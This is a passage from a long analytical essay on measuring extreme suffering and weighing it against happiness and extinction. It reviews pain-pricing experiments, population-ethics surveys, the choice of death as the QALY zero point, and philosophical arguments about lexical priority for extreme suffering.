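Most readers will have an opinion on whether 2,800 is plausible, and few will defend 315,000. Working backwards therefore settles some cases without a scale, though fewer for people who accept the upper end of Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's range.

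### Severity against duration

Better evidence for such weights would need an experiment in which subjects choose between short, severe pain and long, mild pain. In April 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities held a workshop at the University of British Columbia, where animal welfare scientists, pain scientists and philosophers looked for such an experiment but did not find a design they trusted.

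In one approach, an animal learns that one place brings a short, severe pain and another a longer, milder one. If it then spends equal time in each, the two pains are equally bad to it. The organisers expect this method to exaggerate severity, because an animal may be unable to make itself enter the place it associates with agony, even when the alternative is worse overall. Another approach measures how hard an animal will work to avoid each pain. This probably understates severity, since no animal can press a lever 100,000 times harder. Because the biases are opposite, the two methods could still give upper and lower bounds on severity, but the organisers thought the biases were too large for the results to converge.

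The pains would also be too mild. One of the more promising proposals compared an injection that hurts for 60 to 90 minutes with another that causes about three weeks of heightened sensitivity. Both are much milder than scalding. Even a clear result for moderate pains would not show whether the step from moderate to excruciating pain is about the same size or far larger.

The organisers concluded that, without better evidence, a harm of at least moderate severity that lasts thousands of times longer should count as worse than a more severe but shorter one. They gave about a 20 percent chance that the most severe harms to farmed animals are at least as bad overall as the longest-lasting ones. They reasoned that a huge ratio between the worst pain and the mildest would not change the decision, because chronic lameness and hunger are well above the mildest. The decision depends instead on the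 ratio between the worst pain and moderate pain. Wallenstein's curves suggest that this ratio is three or four, but nobody has measured pain at the extreme.

Their presumption depends on agony being brief. The Welfare Footprint researchers think excruciating pain is unlikely to last for hours without the nervous system shutting down, but cluster headaches can last for three hours. Either most of these attacks don't meet the definition of excruciating pain, or the body can endure more than the researchers suppose. If agony lasted for years, duration would no longer be a reason to give the milder harm priority.

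### Pricing pain in money

Money can serve as a pain scale with familiar units and no obvious maximum. Garagnani and colleagues used it in three experiments with 330 healthy adults in Zurich. Each person felt one painful stimulus on the forearm and rated it on the three standard scales, then chose repeatedly between 10 Swiss francs without pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. Someone who refused the pain at 17.50 francs but accepted it at 20 had priced it at 10 francs, because the painless option already paid 10. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

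The first experiment used weaker or stronger electric shocks, and the second used heat of 48°C or 50°C for five seconds. In the third, everyone felt the 50°C heat after treatment with either a numbing cream or a placebo. Each person was in only one group, so the experiments tested whether a scale works across people.

| Experiment | Average price, less and more painful condition | Average numerical rating, converted to 0–100 | Effect size, price | Effect size, rating |
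|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 5.6 and 16.4 francs | 49 and 59 | 1.72 | 0.45 |
| Heat | 4.5 and 18.1 francs | 39 and 54 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Numbing cream or placebo | 5.2 and 20.7 francs | 67 and 56 | 1.84 | −0.49 |

An effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them, and anything above 1.2 counts as very large. Prices distinguished the groups far better than ratings did. In the third experiment, people who had received the numbing cream even rated their pain higher than the placebo group did. Nearly all the participants thought they had received the placebo, and Garagnani and colleagues suggest that people who expected complete relief overreacted to the pain they still felt.

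The prices also imply larger ratios than the ratings do, since two extra degrees quadrupled the average price but raised the average rating by only about a third. This fits the idea that rating scales compress differences, and the prices come from real choices about pain people had just felt. But it is hard to conclude from a fourfold price that the pain was four times as bad. In the placebo group, everyone's price on the main version of the task was between 15 and 30 francs, although their reported incomes ran from zero to a million. They may have agreed about how bad the pain was, or only about a reasonable fee for five seconds of discomfort in a laboratory. In an earlier auction experiment, the price people paid for relief depended strongly on how intense their recent pains had been and on how much cash they had on hand.

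Carlos Alós-Ferrer, one of the researchers, accepts in New Atlas' *Pain gets a price tag* that different people will put different prices on the same pain. In a drug trial, random assignment deals with this by putting rich and poor participants in both groups, but it does not make one person's agony comparable with another's. Very large sums would also distort comparisons between one person's own pains, because an extra franc matters less to someone who is already rich. Someone who wants a million francs for one pain and 20 for another does not necessarily find the first 50,000 times as bad.

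The method also requires a real prospect of feeling the pain again, so it cannot be used to measure the most extreme pain. The canton's ethics committee approved the study by Garagnani and colleagues, who chose temperatures that would not damage skin and excluded people with chronic pain or severe depression. They tested only two moderate levels, and participants could leave at any time. Excruciating pain is by definition pain that people try to escape within seconds, so volunteers who were free to stop would do so. A payment large enough to keep them there would put pressure on anyone who needed the money, and continuing after a volunteer asked to stop would be torture.

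Researchers could ask cluster headache patients how much money they would accept to have another attack like those they have already had, which would not require hurting anyone. The question would have to be hypothetical, because researchers could not ethically pay patients to go without treatment, and Garagnani and colleagues say that hypothetical prices need separate validation. If a patient turned down every sum, the study would also have no value for that patient's pain, just as a trade-off interview produces no value for someone who turns down fifty healthy years.

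## Surveys of how much suffering people think happiness can outweigh

Pain ratings and prices compare one pain with another, but weighing extreme suffering against extinction also requires knowing how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. A few researchers have asked people this directly. Some people want one part happiness for each part suffering, while others say no amount of happiness would be enough. Changing the question can move the typical answer from three parts happiness per part suffering to a hundred.

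### How many people must be happy

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, describe nine online experiments with Americans. (Their abstract counts 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for the nine experiments add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 passed the checks.)

In the first experiment, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people in which some always feel something like falling in love and the rest always feel something like torture. They said what percentage of people would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive rather than negative", meaning that it would be better for it to exist than not. Another group imagined that everyone alternates between the two feelings, and said what percentage of the time people would have to be happy. The average answers were 76 percent of people and 75 percent of the time, or about three parts happiness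 to one part suffering.

Later experiments varied the intensity. These are the average answers about populations:

| Happiness | Suffering | Share who must be happy | Standard deviation | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love | Like torture | 76% | 17 | 3.1 |
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 20 | 2.6 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 21 | 4.5 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 26 | 1.6 |
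| Mild | Mild | 65% | 15 | 1.8 |
| Mild, "equally intense" | Mild, "equally intense" | 62% | 13 | 1.6 |

For the four rows in the middle, participants saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. Someone who took those numbers literally and weighed happiness and suffering equally would want over a hundred mildly happy people for each person in extreme suffering, so more than 99 percent of people would have to be happy. The average answer was 82 percent. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, 1 percent would have been enough, but the average answer was 62 percent. Some participants may have placed "mildly happy" well above +1, which would narrow the gap, but they still do not seem to have treated 100 as a hundred times as much as 1.

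Some people also misread the zero. In a later experiment with the same scale, the researchers excluded 159 of 622 recruits because they did not know that 0 meant feeling neither good nor bad. Most of them thought it meant extreme unhappiness.

### What "equally intense" assumes

People may ask for more happiness than suffering because they think suffering matters more, or because they think torture is a stronger experience than falling in love. To separate these explanations, Caviola and colleagues told participants in the last experiment in the table that the two feelings were equally intense, so that anyone in the hypothetical world who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. Only four participants rejected this premise. The average answer was still above 50 percent, but the most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants answered either 50 or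 51 percent.

This explanation defines intensity by an exchange rate. Two feelings count as equally intense if the people who have them would trade an hour of one for an hour of the other. The researchers therefore set the rate at which the people in the story trade, and the extra weight of about 1.6 is a moral judgement on top of it. For real torture, the underlying rate is disputed, and the experiment doesn't help settle it. If a victim would want 200 hours of great happiness to make up for one hour of torture, a moral weight of 1.6 raises the figure to 320, but if the victim would want two hours, the same weight raises it to only 3.2.

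Researchers also couldn't simply repeat the study with torture, because they would first have to name a happiness as intense as torture. The study used mild feelings because participants would find equal intensity easier to imagine. The scale from −100 to +100 has the same weakness, because it gives the worst suffering and the best bliss numbers of the same size even though they may not be equally intense.

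### Symmetry or asymmetry

Two other experiments gave a different result. Participants judged how much better or worse a world would become if it gained one person at +100 or −100. They answered on a seven-point scale. The table shows how far the average answers were from the midpoint, "equally good".

| World before the addition | One extremely happy person | One extremely unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
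| 1 million people at 0 | +1.06 | −0.92 |
| Nobody | +1.64 | −1.62 |
| 10 billion people at 0 | +0.74 | −0.86 |

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill emphasised these answers, in which people were as positive about creating a happy person as they were negative about creating an unhappy one. The answers count against the view that creating a happy life has no value, a view that would make extinction much less of a loss. They are weaker evidence that people weigh happiness and suffering equally, because someone who thinks a life of torture is a thousand times as bad as a life of bliss is good can still choose "much worse" for the first and "much better" for the second.

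Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering accepts MacAskill's summary of that question but thinks the study as a whole supports an asymmetry. Vinding cites the three-to-one average, the experiment with equal intensities, and a pilot study of 172 people. The pilot study asked how many generally happy people a world with 10 generally suffering people would need before participants would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each suffering one.

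That rate is more than thirty times the rate for torture in the main study, although people who "generally suffer" are presumably better off than people who feel tortured all the time. The button may explain part of the difference, since it made participants responsible for the suffering. The answer format may also have contributed, because a hundred to one is 99.01% and a thousand to one is 99.9%, so very different views look almost the same. The forecasting survey described earlier showed a similar effect when its organisers replaced percentages with odds.

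An older pilot study by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman also used a button, which would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute each of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 participants refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of people receiving the pleasure would change their mind. When the pleasure went to a single person instead, the least that any participant demanded was 800 minutes of it.

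In a review for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, Bruers (2025) suspects that the question's wording created the apparent asymmetry (*Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*). Caviola and colleagues asked only what share of people must be happy for a world to be positive. Someone might call a world positive once 75 percent are happy, call it negative once 75 percent are unhappy, and have no firm opinion in between. This person would answer 75 percent and appear to give suffering three times as much weight as happiness, despite weighing them equally. Asking for both thresholds would test this idea, but David Reinstein, who quotes the argument in his summary of the evaluations, searched for follow-up studies and found none.

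### Larger populations

The Center for Reducing Suffering also relies on an experiment about population size. Participants compared two civilisations, one ten times the size of the other, in which everyone was equally happy or equally unhappy. They rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger one).

| Everyone is | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
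|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

As population sizes grew, people lost interest in a larger happy civilisation and became more opposed to a larger unhappy one. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that most people therefore value preventing vast suffering more than creating vast happiness, and that the gap may widen further at astronomical scales.

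The neutral row weakens the second part of that argument. People also turned against larger civilisations whose members were neither happy nor unhappy, and some mentioned overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out. Relative to the neutral ratings, the aversion to the larger unhappy civilisation shrinks from 1.61 points to 1.16 as the populations grow, and the preference for the larger happy one shrinks from 0.47 to 0.23. The aversion remains much stronger than the preference, so the asymmetry is real, but its growth may come from a general dislike of huge populations.

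Other answers suggest that most participants did not multiply numbers of people by intensity. On average, they were undecided between 1,000 people at −100 and a billion people at −50. Treated as a person trade-off, that would make −100 a million times as bad as −50. But participants also preferred a world with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to a world with only the first 1,000, which suggests that they were comparing averages. When Caviola and colleagues asked people to calculate the total unhappiness of a population, only about a quarter got it right.

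### One minute of burning

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, asked people about a trade within their own lives. Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare* describes answers from 99 online workers in November 2015. A genie offers extra years of happy, youthful life at the end of their natural lives, on condition that they first burn in gasoline for one minute. The survey offered five answers, four of which imply an exchange rate:

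| Extra years demanded | Minutes of happy life per minute of burning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Up to 526,000 |
| 1 to 5 | 526,000 to 2.6 million |
| 5 to 15 | 2.6 million to 7.9 million |
| 15 to 1 trillion trillion trillion | 7.9 million to about 5 × 10⁴¹ |
| No number would be enough | None |

About 45 percent chose the last answer. With 99 respondents, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, and online workers are not a random sample of the public.

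The fourth band covers almost 35 orders of magnitude, so it groups someone who wants 20 years with someone who wants a billion. Tomasik concedes that the huge numbers may have influenced people's answers. Respondents may also have distrusted the genie, expected the burns to last (Tomasik meant the genie to heal them), cared little about distant years, or not wanted a longer life. Someone who turned down the offer for any of these reasons may not think that a minute of agony outweighs any amount of happiness.

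These refusals are still hard to reconcile with the first experiment by Caviola and colleagues, in which people on average approved of lives that feel like torture a quarter of the time, or 20 years in a life of 80. Almost half of Tomasik's respondents turned down a single minute of burning, whatever they were offered in return. They had to imagine being burned themselves, while participants in the first experiment were judging the lives of imaginary people. Caviola and colleagues did ask their participants whether they would relive the worst day of their own lives in order to relive the best. Those who were less willing demanded more happiness for the imaginary world, but the correlation was only 0.11.

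### Averaging people who refuse

Suppose researchers ask 100 people how many happy lives outweigh one life of agony, and 55 say one while 45 say that no number is enough. As in the trade-off interviews, the average depends on how the analyst treats the 45 refusals.

| Treatment of the answers | Happy lives per life of agony |
|---|---|
| Leave out the refusals | 1 |
| Count each refusal as 1,000 | 451 |
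| Count each refusal as 1 million | About 450,000 |
| Convert all answers to percentages and average them | 2.6 |
| Take the median | 1 |

If six more people refused, the median would become a refusal too. The row with percentages counts a one-to-one answer as 50 percent and a refusal as 100 percent, which gives an average of 72.5 percent. That looks like the most reasonable result, but nobody in the sample holds that view. It is close to the real answer for extreme happiness and extreme suffering.

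The real answers were less polarised than that, but the averages could still include many refusals. If a quarter of people had said 51 percent, half 76 and a quarter 100, the mean and standard deviation would be almost the same as in the first experiment. Reinstein quotes an anonymous reviewer who calls it a "statistical fallacy" to report the average of such different moral positions as what people believe. *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) takes the data as a sign that ordinary people resist a purely arithmetic approach to welfare.

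*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) turns average answers from these surveys into a fixed weight for suffering. In life-rating surveys across more than 150 countries, people rated their lives at 5.3 out of 10 on average, slightly above the midpoint. Contestabile counts every score below 5 twice and concludes that suffering predominates worldwide. The balance would stay positive for the third of participants in the weighting surveys who gave equal weight to equally intense feelings, but for a person who thinks nothing can outweigh torture, it would be negative as long as anyone is being tortured. A weight of 2 represents neither view. It also comes partly from questions about torture, yet Contestabile applies it to scores such as 4, which may mean only mild dissatisfaction.

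### Values and forecasts

Whether humanity's survival is worth having depends on more than this exchange rate. In 2018 David Althaus, later a co-author of the study with Caviola, proposed keeping two ratios apart. The normative ratio, N, is the exchange rate a person endorses, in units of happiness per unit of suffering. The expected ratio, E, is how much happiness the person expects the future to contain for each unit of suffering. If the future holds H units of happiness and S units of suffering, then

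value of the future = H − N × S

which is positive when H/S, the expected ratio, is greater than N. The further E exceeds N, the stronger the case for preventing extinction. The further N exceeds E, the stronger the case for preventing suffering.

Two people can therefore have different reasons for thinking the future looks bad. One has an N of 1 but expects twice as much suffering as happiness. The other expects ten times as much happiness as suffering but has an N of 100. Good news about living conditions could soon change the first person's mind, while the second would need to expect a far happier future or adopt different values.

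Althaus also doubted that one N would cover every kind of suffering. A person might demand many years of happiness in return for a minute of torture but accept a week of depression in return for one good hour. Althaus suggested giving a few hundred people about thirty dilemmas. If the same people demanded the most happiness in most of the dilemmas, it would make sense to speak of a person's general exchange rate.

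### Asking about extinction directly

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the public to choose between human extinction and mass suffering. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) called for polls in which people rank AI suffering against other AI risks and say what they would give up to prevent it.

Existing polls cover the two outcomes separately. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9 percent of participants in a 2023 survey agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 67.9 percent agreed that if a language model developed the capacity to suffer, we must make sure not to cause it unnecessary suffering. A person can agree with both statements without a view on which outcome is worse. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) has one slider for the impact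 of an AI dystopia and another for the collapse of civilisation. Both sliders stop at "catastrophic", so they cannot rank two outcomes that both get the top rating, and the Delphi study's scale has the same limit.

Caviola and colleagues asked participants for the ideal size of a civilisation in which everyone is unhappy. The median answer was 100 people. The researchers suggest that some participants may have answered above zero because they value humanity's continued existence for its own sake, although the instructions did not say whether other people existed elsewhere.

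In March 2025, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good, voted on whether to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction or improving the futures in which humanity survives. The voters were self-selected. Improving the future can also mean making a good future better, as well as preventing a terrible one. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), one commenter wanted to focus on making sure that the future isn't full of suffering. Another thought that a surviving civilisation would probably have positive value, but not robustly so. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford doubted that the choice was clear-cut, because much of the work on catastrophic risk deals with threats short of extinction. A vote for improving the future could therefore come from a high N, a low E or a belief that extinction is unlikely.

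## Arguments about the zero point and about suffering that nothing can outweigh

Every method described so far has trouble measuring the worst states. Interviews have a lowest possible score, pain ratings stop at 10, and some people refuse every trade. Better methods might solve these problems, but part of the difficulty may lie in what researchers are trying to measure. Death may be the wrong zero point, and some people's values may not fit on any scale of finite numbers.

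### Whether death belongs at zero

Researchers set the value of death at 0 largely for convenience. In *Drop Dead*, Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020) trace the choice to a 1970 health index that measured how well people could carry out daily activities. A dead person can carry out none, so death was the bottom of that scale. In 1972, Torrance and colleagues based a similar index on preferences. They kept death at 0 but allowed for states worse than death, and they called the choice of end points arbitrary.

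Sampson and colleagues think health economists should stop using death as an anchor, and they defend five claims:

1. Theories of measurement and utility do not require death as an anchor.
2. Analysts can calculate a gain in QALYs without knowing which states are worse than dead.
3. Cost-effectiveness analysis does not need a value for death relative to states of health.
4. Anchoring at death makes valuation studies hard to conduct and their results hard to interpret.
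5. Other states could serve as anchors and would have advantages.

Plenty of evidence supports the fourth claim. People's attitudes to euthanasia affect the values they give to illnesses. Of 66 valuation studies in one review, 36 excluded answers because of how respondents had treated death. The EQ-5D also describes a dead person awkwardly, as someone in state 55511, who can't do anything but has no pain or anxiety. That state often has a value above 0.

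People also disagree about where death belongs on the scale. Macran and Kind (2001), in *"Death" and the valuation of health-related quality of life*, asked 253 adults in North Yorkshire to rank and rate 19 EQ-5D states, and let them put "dead" anywhere. A small group placed it relatively high, apparently on purpose. Such answers can distort an average, because the usual formula divides by the distance between death and full health. Suppose ten people all rate an illness 40 out of 100. Nine of them put death at 10, which gives the illness a value of 0.33, and one puts death at 90, which gives −5. That one answer pulls the average below zero, to −0.2.

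The second claim is correct for treatments that leave the length of life unchanged. If a patient would live T₁ years at a value of u₁ without treatment and T₂ years at a value of u₂ with it, then

gain = T₂ × u₂ − T₁ × u₁

Adding a constant c to both values changes the gain by c × (T₂ − T₁), so the position of the zero affects the gain only if the treatment changes how long the patient lives.

Suppose an illness has a value of 0.5 and the worst state −0.5. If an analyst moves the zero down to the worst state and keeps full health at 1, the value of the illness rises to 0.67.

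| QALYs gained | Death at 0 | Worst state at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of life with the illness | 5 | 6.7 |
| A cure for ten years, with no change in length of life | 5 | 3.3 |

The two treatments are equally good on the first scale, but on the second scale the extra years are worth twice as much as the cure. Sampson and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that dead people get no QALYs under any anchor, because they have no years to multiply. That is true, but the anchor still determines how much an extra year is worth to someone who is alive. The third claim therefore seems wrong for any health service that pays both to extend lives and to improve them.

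The zero matters even more when the alternative is extinction, which removes all future years. If the worst state were set at 0, no life could have a negative value, and a century of agony for everyone would be no worse than extinction simply because of where the zero was placed. Sampson and colleagues limit their argument to gains within health care and accept that comparing absolute values would require a ratio scale.

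### What could stand in for nonexistence

The worst imaginable state and the worst state in the questionnaire, two of the anchors that Sampson and colleagues suggest, both have this problem. The anchor "a state as bad as being dead" keeps the zero point where it is and only spares respondents from valuing death itself. In two small studies, this wording produced similar values and more usable answers.

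Unconsciousness looks more promising than death as a zero point for measuring suffering. An unconscious person presumably feels nothing, and unconsciousness can last for only an hour. Researchers could ask people whether they would rather be unconscious for an hour or spend it in a certain kind of pain, without asking them to imagine giving up years of life. In a 1996 study of short illnesses, Buckingham and colleagues used sleep in a similar way, treating it as close to oblivion.

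However, people don't treat unconsciousness as equivalent to death. In the British study of the 1990s, respondents ranked it above death on average, although some groups gave it a value below 0. Respondents may have been thinking of the chance of waking up, or of the burden on their families. Sleep is also a problematic zero point, since many people enjoy it and feel better afterwards.

Extinction also involves more than the state of being dead, because billions of people would die and later generations would never exist. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding describes once believing that failing to create a happy person was as bad as a death, because both leave the world with less happy life. Vinding now thinks that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated wishes it involves, neither of which affects people who never exist. On this view, the absence of future generations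 is no loss, but for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, it could be nearly all of the loss from extinction. Trade-off interviews can't settle this disagreement, because interviewers ask living people about their own deaths.

### Risks small enough to accept

Expected utility theory does not provide a natural zero either. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when numbers can represent a person's preferences among gambles. The preferences must meet four conditions:

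- **Completeness:** the person prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which of them the person prefers.
- **Continuity:** if the person prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p, between 0 and 1, at which B is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of A and 1 − p of C.

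If all four hold, each outcome has a finite utility, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The utilities form an interval scale, so their zero is arbitrary.

Continuity causes the most trouble for extreme suffering. Suppose someone has a mild headache that will last all day, and a pill would cure it at once but carries a small risk of a year of agony. Continuity requires that at some level of risk, taking the pill and keeping the headache are equally good. If that risk is one in a billion, the year of agony is a billion times as bad as the headache.

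There is no such number for someone who would refuse the pill at any risk above zero. This person gives avoiding agony lexical priority over avoiding headaches. If they would also refuse to accept any risk of agony in exchange for a long and healthy life, a trade-off interview would still record a finite value, but only the lowest one it allows.

An interview can't prove that someone has such preferences, because the interviewer can ask about only a limited number of risks. A person who refuses a risk of one in a million might accept one in a trillion. Most people would drive to a pharmacy for headache pills, although the drive carries some risk of severe burns in a crash. They may be accepting that risk, or they may not be thinking about it. The same doubt applies to people who would not burn for a minute in return for any number of happy years.

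If agony has a value of minus infinity, expected value cannot distinguish a small risk of it from a large one. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith imagines a doctor choosing among three medicines that all cure a fatal disease but carry a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a one-in-100-million risk of a fatal reaction. If a death is infinitely bad, all three medicines have an expected value of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to choose the safest.

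Smith's solution starts with values with more than one dimension. In a simple version, the doctor compares the risks of death first and considers side effects only to break a tie, so the safest medicine now ranks best. Extreme suffering could be valued this way too, but then no amount of ordinary happiness could offset it.

### Mogensen's argument

Many people who believe that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering find this obvious when they think about torture. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that it also follows from five premises that many philosophers would accept separately. Three of them concern how to rank populations in general:

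- **Completeness:** of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Separability:** adding the same group of people to two populations does not change which of the two is better.

The other two concern bad lives:

- **Torture:** some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living but not quite.
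- **Outweighing:** however many good lives we add to the world, adding enough bad lives with them makes the world worse overall, even if the bad lives are only just not worth living.

The first step of the proof is that even a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than, say, a million slightly bad lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the torture premise.

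According to the outweighing premise, enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of wonderful lives, so that adding both groups would make the world worse. A single tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so adding it with the wonderful lives instead must also make the world worse. Therefore, no number of wonderful lives can justify adding one tortured life.

Mogensen does not claim that we should accept this conclusion, but shows that every way of avoiding it has a cost.

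| Premise to give up | What follows |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The conclusion still holds for some larger number of tortured lives |
| Separability | Whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived |
| Torture | Enough slightly bad lives may be worse than ten billion lives of agony |
| Outweighing | Some lives are so good that they can justify any number of slightly bad ones |

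Mogensen cannot take giving up transitivity seriously, and giving up completeness helps very little. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people. If it takes ten billion tortured lives to outweigh everything else, the expected number of such lives will exceed that unless each person's chance of living one is below one in a billion billion.

The torture premise seems the most vulnerable, because it already assumes that some harms are worse than any number of lesser ones. If a tortured life is a million times as bad as a slightly bad one, then ten quadrillion slightly bad lives are as bad as ten billion tortured ones, and the premise is false. The argument will therefore not persuade anyone who thinks that all suffering fits on one finite scale. It is more of a challenge to people who think that no number of headaches could be as bad as torture but that enough happiness could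 outweigh torture.

The conclusion is also about whole lives, so it does not imply that nothing can outweigh a minute of burning in an otherwise good life.

Some philosophers find support for the view that nothing can outweigh some suffering in Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a room. Mogensen thinks readers object mainly to using the child for other people's benefit. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country and that rescuing her would destroy the city's happiness, he no longer has the intuition that she must be rescued. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* responds that the child's misery, though terrible, is mild compared with the worst that could happen to someone.

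Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with the conclusion is that it appears to make the end of all sentient life desirable, since some future lives will almost certainly be terrible. The Center for Reducing Suffering disagrees. It argues that the conclusion compares tortured lives only with good ones, so someone can accept it and still think that killing everyone would be worse. It also argues that human extinction would leave wild animals to suffer, while humanity, if it survived, might one day abolish extreme suffering. These are good reasons not to infer that human extinction would be an improvement, but they are weaker if all sentient life ended peacefully and permanently. The Center questions whether that would be bad at all.

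### From agony to discomfort in small steps

A standard objection to lexical views is that they need a boundary somewhere between mild and extreme suffering. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) illustrates this with a view on which one day of burning at 500°C is worse than any amount of time spent uncomfortably hot at 50°C. Ten days at 490°C may seem worse than one day at 500°C, a hundred days at 480°C worse still, and so on down to 10⁴⁵ days at 50°C. If each stage is worse than the one before, the last must be worse than the first, which contradicts the view.

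Anyone who accepts every step also accepts a limit on how bad the burning can be. Each drop of ten degrees reduces the badness of a day by less than a factor of ten, so a day at 500°C is less than 10⁴⁵ times as bad as a day at 50°C. The universe is only about 5 × 10¹² days old, so a finite ratio of that size could still make extreme suffering outweigh all the discomfort that will ever exist.

Vinding replies that the example confuses heat with suffering, because a person who spent years at 50°C would eventually feel much worse than uncomfortably hot. Vinding suggests placing the threshold where suffering becomes unbearable, meaning so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. That point depends on the person and on how long the pain lasts, and it may not be sharp. Researchers could measure suffering against such a threshold without using ratios, by counting the time people spend above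 it, as Parra did for cluster headaches.

Even if someone restates the sequence in terms of how the experiences feel, no single step has to contain the break, Vinding argues in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020), using a result by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. For example, the sequence could run from one stubbed toe to one second of torture, then two seconds, then three. Enough of each item could outweigh the next one, even though no number of stubbed toes would outweigh three seconds of torture.

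This reply conflicts with the first step of Mogensen's proof. If a million stubbed toes are at least as bad as one second of torture, then three million should be at least as bad as three seconds. To avoid this conclusion, Vinding has to say that the badness of one second depends on the others. That is plausible when one person endures all three seconds, since the third may feel worse because of the first two, but it is much less plausible when three people who never meet each endure one second.

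In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley finds a similar problem for lexical views about good lives that keep transitivity and separability. On any such view, either some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or the ranking of populations has very large gaps.

*Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding 2022) collects several other replies. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem accepts a sharp boundary between discomfort and genuine pain. Others let each additional mild harm count for less. If the first headache counts as 1, the second as ½ and the third as ¼, the total never reaches 2, so a harm of 2 is worse than any number of headaches. Smith objects that this gives less weight to some people's wellbeing than to other people's. Another reply, based on work by Simon Knutsson, is that one state can be lexically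 worse than another to a degree. It might be 1 percent true that each state is lexically worse than the next mildest, and fully true that it is lexically worse than the state a hundred steps milder.

Each of these options has a drawback, but so does rejecting lexical priority. Someone who rejects it because of the sequence has to accept that enough moments of mild discomfort would be worse than a day of burning.

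### When tiny risks decide everything

Lexical views also face a problem with uncertainty. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to treat an action that might cause a harm that has lexical priority.

The strictest way is to reject the action whenever that chance is above zero. Almost everything we do has some tiny chance of causing almost any harm, so this would rule out nearly every action. Another way is to give the harm priority only when it is certain. Since hardly anything is certain, the priority would almost never apply.

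The remaining way is to set a threshold, such as one in 1,000, and ignore risks of extreme suffering below it. If two projects each carried a risk of nine in 10,000, each would then be acceptable if its benefits were large enough, whether or not the other went ahead. Together they would carry a risk of about 18 in 10,000, which would be unacceptable whatever the benefits. Huemer finds it implausible that two actions could each be right regardless of the other but wrong together.

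Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering — in practice*, answers that lexical views can work with expected amounts of extreme suffering. Suppose we can help either a billion small animals, each with a 10 percent chance of being capable of extreme suffering, or a million larger ones, each with a 51 percent chance. The expected number capable of extreme suffering is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so we should help the small animals. Vinding adds that reducing extreme suffering well takes many kinds of knowledge and cooperation, so it need not lead to a narrow life. Relieving mild suffering also has value, partly because we often can't tell how badly someone else is suffering.

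This is a workable way to compare actions that all carry some risk, but it accepts much of what Huemer finds objectionable. Ordinary happiness would matter only for its effects on extreme suffering, or as a tie-breaker. The goodness of the lives lost in an extinction could not outweigh even a tiny increase in expected extreme suffering. An analyst would therefore not need an exchange rate between the two, but would still need to know how likely extreme suffering was, how many beings would endure it and for how long.

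Smith defends a version of the threshold view in which we may ignore sufficiently small risks. To avoid that view's problems, Smith measures how small a risk is by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of by its probability. But if a rule of this kind classed a future of mass torture as remote enough to ignore, lexical priority would have no effect in one of the cases where it seems most important.

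### Preferences and experiences

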